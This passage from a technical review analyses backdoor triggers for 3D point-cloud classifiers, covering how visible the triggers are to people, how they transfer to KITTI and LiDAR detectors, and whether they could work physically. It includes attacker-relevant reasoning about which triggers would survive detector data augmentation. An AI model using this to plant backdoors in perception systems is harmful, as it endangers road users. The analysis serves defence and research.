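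The Wasserstein distance detects uneven spacing that the Chamfer distance misses. When *iBA* trained its autoencoder without the term that penalises bunched points, the Chamfer distance on ModelNet10 rose only from 0.20 to 0.21, but the Wasserstein distance rose from 0.81 to 1.41. A viewer would presumably notice the clumps and gaps. But the Wasserstein distance would also be zero for the ring after a 10° turn, because each moved point could be matched with its neighbour's old position.

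The attacker trains the triggers of SPBA and IBAPC together with the victim's network, and their scores depend heavily on which network that is. On ModelNet40, SPBA's Chamfer score in the same units is 0.26 for PointNet but 0.011 for PointNet++, a factor of about 24. A single visibility figure, such as the average over four networks (0.11 for SPBA and 0.15 for IBAPC), can therefore obscure large differences between networks.

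The distances can't show whether people are less sensitive to changes where the surface is complicated, as SPBA assumes. The average Chamfer score was 0.108 for the most complicated patches, 0.116 for the smoothest and 0.129 for random ones, but the formula treats a movement on a smooth vase the same as an equally large one among its flowers. Testing the assumption would require people to compare equally large changes in smooth and complicated areas.

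### Ratings of suspicion

Gao and colleagues mixed clean and triggered clouds at random and showed them to 20 people, who rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that some of the samples had been modified. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* used the same design, and its 20 participants rated how likely it was that a sample had been maliciously modified. In both studies, a lower score means less suspicion.

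| Trigger | Gao and colleagues: ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart | SPBA study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.79 |
| Rotation | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.33 |
| IRBA | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 4.05 |
| IBAPC | – | – | – | 2.76 |
| SPBA | – | – | – | 1.53 |

People noticed the ball in both studies. IRBA scored between 1.4 and 2.4 in its designers' study but 4.05 in the later one, well above the midpoint of the scale.

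Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 1.6 points between the two studies. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, which would be typical for such a scale, an average over 20 people is uncertain by about half a point either way. That uncertainty does make the difference between rotation and IRBA in Gao and colleagues' results doubtful, and the order of the two also changes from one dataset to the next.

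A stronger warp in the later study does not obviously explain the difference either, since the ratio of IRBA's Chamfer score to the rotation's is about the same in both papers. The wording of the questions may have contributed, because doubting "some of the samples" in a set is different from doubting one sample. The other triggers shown may also have contributed, since a warp looks inconspicuous next to an obvious ball but may look crude next to SPBA's small changes.

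The main weakness of both designs is the lack of a separate score for clean clouds. If people gave an untouched ModelNet40 set 2.4 as well, IRBA's 2.4 would mean that nobody had noticed the warp, but if they gave it 1.0, some of them had noticed. Rating clean sets too would have taken little extra work and made the ratings much more useful. It would also have let the researchers count how often a person rated a triggered set above a clean one. A result of 50% would mean that people can't tell them apart.

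The SPBA study allows a rough comparison between people's suspicion and Chamfer distance. The four triggers that add no points are in the same order on both measures: SPBA, IBAPC, rotation, IRBA. The ball, which does add points, has a lower Chamfer distance than rotation or IRBA but drew the most suspicion. Chamfer distance may therefore be a fair guide for comparing one deformation with another, though four triggers are little evidence, and a poor guide for comparing deformations with added points.

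The paper's description of its study does not say which network's SPBA trigger people saw. The Chamfer score differs 24-fold between PointNet and PointNet++, so the 1.53 may not hold for all networks.

### Choosing the best-looking cloud

*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* instead showed participants still images of four point clouds and asked them to pick the one that was "the best and of the highest quality". All four clouds showed the same kind of object, such as an airplane or a toilet. In each of the ten questions, one cloud was altered by UAtt3D, and the other three came from unmodified objects, other backdoor attacks, or attacks on already trained models. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, but the 1,760 answers are consistent with 176 people answering all ten questions.

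| Cloud | Times chosen | Questions that included it | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAtt3D | 1,419 | 1,760 | 80.6 |
| Unmodified | 170 | 880 | 19.3 |
| IBAPC | 78 | 1,056 | 7.4 |
| Ball | 19 | 352 | 5.4 |
| IRBA | 15 | 352 | 4.3 |

The three attacks on trained models had shares between 0.9% and 3.2%.

Someone choosing at random would pick each cloud 25% of the time. People picked the unmodified clouds less often than that, so they can't have been choosing the cloud that looked least tampered with. They seem to have preferred the even spacing that UAtt3D produces, which makes the clumps and gaps of an ordinary cloud look untidy.

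The results for the ball and IRBA also show that this question does not measure detection. People chose the ball in 19 of 352 questions and IRBA in 15, too close to separate them, although the ball aroused far more suspicion than most other triggers in both rating studies. Both shares are low partly because UAtt3D appeared in every question and received four-fifths of the choices, leaving an average of 6.5% for each other cloud.

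The study does suggest that people can tell UAtt3D clouds from clean ones. Unmodified clouds appeared in 880 questions and were chosen in 170. Even if all 171 choices of other attacks came from those questions, people chose UAtt3D in at least 539 of them, more than three times as often as the unmodified cloud. If the two looked the same, people would have chosen them about equally often. An inspector who knew that poisoned clouds look unusually tidy could use the same preference to find them.

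### What a sound test needs

A detection test should force a choice and have a known chance level. For example, a participant sees one clean and one triggered cloud and must say which is triggered. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Unlike ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, forced choices also don't depend on how readily each person calls something suspicious.

The number of answers determines how strong a claim the result can support. Suppose half the answers are right. With 20 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 30% to 70%, so people might detect the trigger quite often. With 100 answers it runs from 40% to 60%, and with 400 from 45% to 55%. These intervals assume independent answers. Many answers from a few people, or about a few objects, provide less information, so a study should include many people and many objects.

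Participants should also get an explanation of the trigger and see examples before the test, because a defender who has read about IRBA would know to look for warped shapes. People might learn to spot the trigger from a few examples, as a simple classifier did in *iBA*, in which case results from untrained viewers would overstate how well the trigger is hidden.

Viewers should be able to rotate and enlarge the cloud, because a still image of 1,024 dots hides depth. A thickened table top, for example, may be obvious from the side but invisible from above. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* used still images. Gao and colleagues do not say whether their participants could rotate the clouds.

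Showing people the original point cloud beside the modified one tests whether they can see the change at all. A defender inspecting a dataset normally has no original, only other objects of the same class, so a second test should show those instead. A trigger that people miss in both tests is much better hidden than one they miss only when the original is absent.

It would also help to test each trigger at more than one strength, which none of the human studies did. A 2.5° rotation works nearly as well as a 10° one, so if people could detect 10° but not 2.5°, an attacker could hide the rotation by using the smaller angle.

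### A changed shape or an unusual pose

Viewers can notice a change without finding it suspicious, and this matters most for rotations. If a chair is turned by 10°, a viewer may see that it faces slightly to one side but have no reason to suspect tampering, because it is still an ordinary chair. A warped chair with oddly thick legs is more suspicious because its shape looks wrong.

For attacks on trained models, Lou similarly distinguishes real deformations from rigid transformations and from point movements that leave the shape unchanged. Researchers need to ask viewers a different question about each. They can ask whether a deformed object has a natural shape, but a rotated object's shape is natural by definition, so they have to ask whether its pose is unusual for the dataset.

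Whether people notice a rotation trigger depends on what else is on the screen. A chair turned by 10° may stand out in a row of chairs that all face forward, but if it is shown alone, the viewer has nothing to compare it with. Letting people rotate the view helps them find deformations but makes a rotation trigger harder to spot unless the display also shows fixed axes. The rating studies do not report these details, so the rotation's scores of 1.7 to 3.33 could reflect either people who missed the turn or people who saw it and did not find it unusual.

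*On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models* calls rotations of up to 2.81° in either direction imperceptible. That range covers the 2.5° version of the trigger but not the usual 10° version, which is more than three times the limit. For 10°, an attacker would do better to argue that the pose looks harmless.

Inspectors can find poisoned training samples more easily by checking labels than by looking for triggers, because most of these attacks use wrong labels, which are visible even if the trigger is hidden. A hidden trigger therefore helps the attacker most when nobody compares shapes with labels, when the attack is clean-label, and after deployment, when inputs have no labels.

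## From clean object models to real scans and vehicle LiDAR

Most experiments on geometric triggers use complete computer models of objects that share an orientation, but a vehicle records partial scans of objects in many poses. Classifiers trained on real scans can still learn these triggers, although the rotation and weighted local transformation (WLT) triggers succeed less often on real scans than on computer models. No one appears to have published a test of a rotation, stretch or warp trigger on a LiDAR detector, which locates road users around a vehicle.

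### What a vehicle records

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser beams from one position, so it records only the side of an object that faces it. The number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance. If a scanner's readings are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide returns about 350 points at 10 m but about 22 at 40 m. In the benchmark experiments, every object has 1,024 points taken from all sides.

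Distance and size therefore affect how clearly a trigger shows up. At 40 m, neighbouring readings are 14 cm apart horizontally. A 10° turn about the vertical axis moves no part of the pedestrian by more than about 4 cm, but it moves the corner of a car by nearly 40 cm.

A classifier gives one label to one object, while a detector processes a whole scene and predicts a box for each object, with its class, position, size and heading. A detector generally works in metres and does not normalise each object separately. Uniform enlargement, which normalisation removes in the classification experiments, could therefore survive as a trigger in detection.

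An attacker who rotates a car by 10° in the training data must also decide whether to rotate its bounding box. If the box is rotated too, the car looks like an ordinary one with a slightly different heading. If it isn't, the box's heading is wrong, and a check of how well boxes fit their points might find the error.

Rotating the recorded points also doesn't reproduce the scan of a car that has actually turned. If a car 20 m directly ahead faces away from the scanner, the scan contains only its rear, even after an attacker rotates the points by 10°. A real car at that angle would also show part of its side. A side 4 m long would span about 0.7 m across the line of sight, or ten columns of readings. A model might learn the missing side as the trigger, in which case a real turned car would not activate the backdoor.

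### Triggers on objects from KITTI

Ning and colleagues ran the closest test on driving data, training classifiers on KITTI's vehicle scans with 5% of the samples poisoned. The next table compares the ASRs (%) with those on ModelNet10. It includes MirrorAttack, a trigger from the same team as *iBA*. Both replace each shape with a neural network's imperfect copy. PT, like PCT, is an attention-based network.

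| Network | Rotation: ModelNet10 | Rotation: KITTI | IRBA: ModelNet10 | IRBA: KITTI | MirrorAttack: ModelNet10 | MirrorAttack: KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 91.7 | 62.8 | 92.8 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 86.1 |
| PointNet++ | 98.7 | 91.9 | 96.1 | 89.5 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| DGCNN | 93.7 | 77.3 | 90.4 | 69.6 | 99.3 | 97.7 |
| PointCNN | 93.6 | 86.7 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| PCT | 87.6 | 81.1 | 75.9 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 99.5 |
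| PT | 99.5 | 68.5 | 91.9 | 66.2 | 98.9 | 98.7 |

On average, the ASR is 16 points lower on KITTI for the rotation and 14 points lower for IRBA, but nearly 4 points higher for MirrorAttack. MirrorAttack's ASR may be higher because its copying network reproduces ragged, partial scans less accurately, which would strengthen the trigger.

The rotation trigger was probably a turn about the x-axis. On PointNet, outlier removal left its ASR at 61.7%, but adding random rotation of up to 20° about the x-axis lowered it to 1.0%, and random rotation hides a turn only if both are about the same axis. A turn about x would also explain why the trigger works on road users. They face in many directions, so a small turn about the vertical axis should be hard to distinguish from natural variation.

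In KITTI's original coordinates, x is horizontal, so unless Ning and colleagues changed the axes, their trigger was a tilt, and vehicles and pedestrians rarely tilt by 10°. The researchers may instead have changed the axes and turned every object to a common heading before training. Either way, the result doesn't show that rotation about the vertical axis can work as a trigger when headings vary freely.

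MirrorAttack was much less robust than its initial ASR suggests. On PointNet, its ASR was still 75.9% after outlier removal and one-axis rotation, but it fell to 11.1% with full-circle rotation about all three axes and to 3.8% with every preprocessing step. IRBA's ASR was still 50.3% after the same three-axis rotation. *iBA* reported almost no effect from three-axis rotation, but its tests used angles of only about 10° and a different network.

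Full-circle rotation also lowered clean accuracy on real scans, by 4.9 to 8.3 points in the five attacks that Ning and colleagues compared. The loss was at most 2.5 points in similar ModelNet10 tests by Gao and colleagues. A consistent upright direction presumably helps a model more when it has only part of an object.

### Indoor scans and damaged models

*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* tested UAtt3D, which rearranges points on an object's surface, on the indoor scans in ScanObjectNN. With DGCNN, the ASR was 91.3%, and clean accuracy was 81.5% both with and without the backdoor. On four versions of ModelNet40 with defective point clouds, the ASR ranged from 97.7% to 99.8%, compared with 92.1% on the undamaged data.

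These results show that noise and defects do not stop a network from learning the trigger, and they make the trigger look harder to detect than the undamaged data suggested. UAtt3D normally makes the number of neighbours per point more even, but on one of the damaged sets the measure of unevenness only fell from 36.3 for clean clouds to 34.5 for triggered ones. The ASR on that set was still 99.7%, so a defender who relied on this measure alone could miss the attack. A second measure, based on a smoothed estimate of point density, did separate the two groups, at 2.78 for clean clouds and 0.73 for triggered ones.

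We can infer little from indoor scans about the sparse LiDAR returns from a distant car. UAtt3D also changes the point cloud after scanning, so the result is not evidence that anyone could build the trigger into a physical object.

### What detector augmentation would cover

Training code for LiDAR detectors such as SECOND and PointPillars commonly mirrors the whole scene from left to right at random, rotates it about the vertical axis by a random angle of up to 45° either way, and scales it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05. It applies the same changes to the bounding boxes. Some recipes also rotate objects individually or paste in objects from other scenes. The ranges vary, so a defender should check the detector's configuration.

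The following table is inferred from geometry, not from attacks on detectors. It assumes that the attacker alters one object and that the training code applies only the three changes to the whole scene.

| Trigger on one object | Likely effect of the augmentation |
|---|---|
| Turn of 10° about the vertical axis | Mostly hides the new heading, but not a missing side |
| Tilt of 10° | Does not hide it |
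| Uniform enlargement by 10% | Hides little of it, though natural variation in size may help |
| Stretch or shear | Does not hide it |
| WLT or a learned deformation | Does not hide it |

When the trigger is a rotation of the car, rotating the whole scene produces clean cars with the same headings as the triggered ones. But it also rotates the lines of sight, so it doesn't create cars that lack points on the side facing the sensor, as digitally rotating a single car does. Rotating individual objects would create such cars in the clean data too, so clean samples should resemble triggered ones more closely.

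For uniform enlargement, the scaling range is too narrow to reflect how much real cars vary in size. Clean objects end up at 0.95 to 1.05 times their original size, and objects enlarged by 10% at 1.045 to 1.155 times, so the ranges barely overlap. Real cars vary in length by more than 10%, so many triggered cars would be hard to tell from larger clean ones. The same is true of a stretch that turns a short car into a longer one of ordinary proportions. A shear would be easier to distinguish, because few clean cars lean to one side.

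Mirroring gives the model left-handed and right-handed versions of a turn or shear. This might make the trigger somewhat harder to learn, but it does not tilt clean, upright cars. Full-circle rotation about all three axes would cover tilts, but it poorly suits detectors whose boxes have a heading and no tilt.

### Existing attacks on detectors

Published backdoors for 3D detection use other triggers. *Mirage* (2026) adds points to LiDAR scenes, *MOBA* (2025) uses the way materials reflect laser light, and *BadFusion* (2024) puts the trigger in the camera image of a system that combines cameras with LiDAR.

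For cyclists, the attack in *Mirage* produced a false car at the cyclist's position in 83% of cases and made the cyclist disappear in 15%. For pedestrians, the figures were 63% and 37%. A single ASR is not enough for a detector because a vehicle might respond differently to a missing pedestrian than to one labelled as a car.

The results also depend on the type of detector. SECOND divides the scene into small 3D cells and keeps height information before flattening the scene into a top-down view. According to *Mirage*, this partly weakens the effect of a dense cluster of points that lacks the 3D structure of a car. The false cars also appeared further from the original object on SECOND, so *Mirage* allowed a larger distance when counting successes. A smooth deformation has a coherent 3D structure and might behave differently, but that needs a direct test.

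### When the output is a shape

*Information Blackhole* tested backdoors that make an autoencoder reconstruct any triggered object as a chosen target, such as a monitor. The attack used no driving data, but it is relevant to detectors because they also predict continuous quantities, such as size and heading. The attacker controls training, which is more access than data poisoning requires.

The paper shows reconstructions of an object warped with WLT, one of the triggers, using 16 anchors and then progressively fewer, down to 12. Using fewer anchors makes the deformation stronger and moves the output from the original shape towards the target. With a weak warp, enough of the original geometry remains for the autoencoder to reconstruct the object almost as usual.

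The measured errors agree with these pictures. The table gives the average Chamfer distance between the output for triggered objects and the target shape, multiplied by 1,000. A lower score means a more successful attack. "Adjusted" refers to the paper's training method, which pushes the compressed codes of triggered objects towards a common distribution so that they keep less information about the original shapes.

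| Dataset | Ball: basic | Ball: adjusted | IRBA: basic | IRBA: adjusted | iBA: basic | iBA: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet10 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| ModelNet40 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| ShapeNetPart | 1.6 | 1.4 | 22.1 | 13.8 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

IRBA's warp gives the worst result on every dataset, with or without the adjustment. On ShapeNetPart, its basic error of 22.1 is nearly four times the same model's error of 5.9 when reconstructing clean objects. Gao and colleagues measured an ASR of 95.6% to 99.2% for IRBA on classifiers for that dataset. A backdoored autoencoder has to replace the whole shape, not just give the target class the highest score as a classifier does.

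A detector lies between the two. A warp might change its label from "pedestrian" to "car" while it still predicts a pedestrian-sized box from the remaining geometry. This is a guess, since the autoencoder study used only ModelNet and ShapeNetPart and did not measure the effect on downstream models. The possibility is a good reason for future detector tests to report errors in size and heading as well as label changes.

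### Physical feasibility

A digital trigger can alter the recorded points directly, but a physical trigger has to survive a new scan. *iBA* argues that only triggers that change the object's surface can do this, because the scanner samples new points each time. By this argument, rotations, stretches and warps could survive, but UAtt3D's point spacing could not.

The same paper tested its own trigger on simulated scans. It converted triggered ModelNet10 clouds into surfaces and sampled new points in two ways. The first spread 1,024 points evenly, as a handheld scanner might, and the second took points from ten evenly spaced horizontal layers to imitate vehicle LiDAR.

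| Input | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original digital clouds | 94.0 | 99.5 |
| Simulated handheld scan | 85.0 | 66.1 |
| Simulated LiDAR scan | 41.5 | 89.9 |

The drop to 66.1% suggests that about a third of the attack's success depended on the arrangement of points, although converting the clouds into surfaces may also have damaged the trigger. The 89.9% is harder to interpret because the model misclassified more than half of the clean objects in the same kind of scan, and there is no control showing how often it gave clean objects the target label. If a tenth of the test objects belonged to the target class and every error put an object in that class, up to 65% of the other clean objects would also have received the target label. *iBA* also acknowledges that the simulation leaves out self-occlusion, where the front of an object hides its back, and calls for real-world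 tests.

A rotation trigger leaves an object's shape unchanged, but ordinary traffic could activate the backdoor by accident. *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* mentions inaccurate calibration as a problem in self-driving cars. Such miscalibration could tilt everything a sensor records, which might activate a backdoor that responds to small tilts. The resulting errors could expose the backdoor during testing.

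Gao and colleagues name autonomous driving as the main application that IRBA threatens. They imagine a manufacturer that trains on a poisoned dataset from an outside supplier, and an attacker who later uses 3D printing or false laser returns to mislead the vehicle. Their experiments, however, use only digital shapes from ModelNet and ShapeNetPart. The poisoning is plausible wherever a manufacturer doesn't check its data, but the physical attack has little support. An attacker could print a warped object, but couldn't use printing to reshape a pedestrian or a car already on the road. False returns would have to imitate a consistent displacement of nearly every point on the object, and Gao and colleagues don't test whether that is possible.
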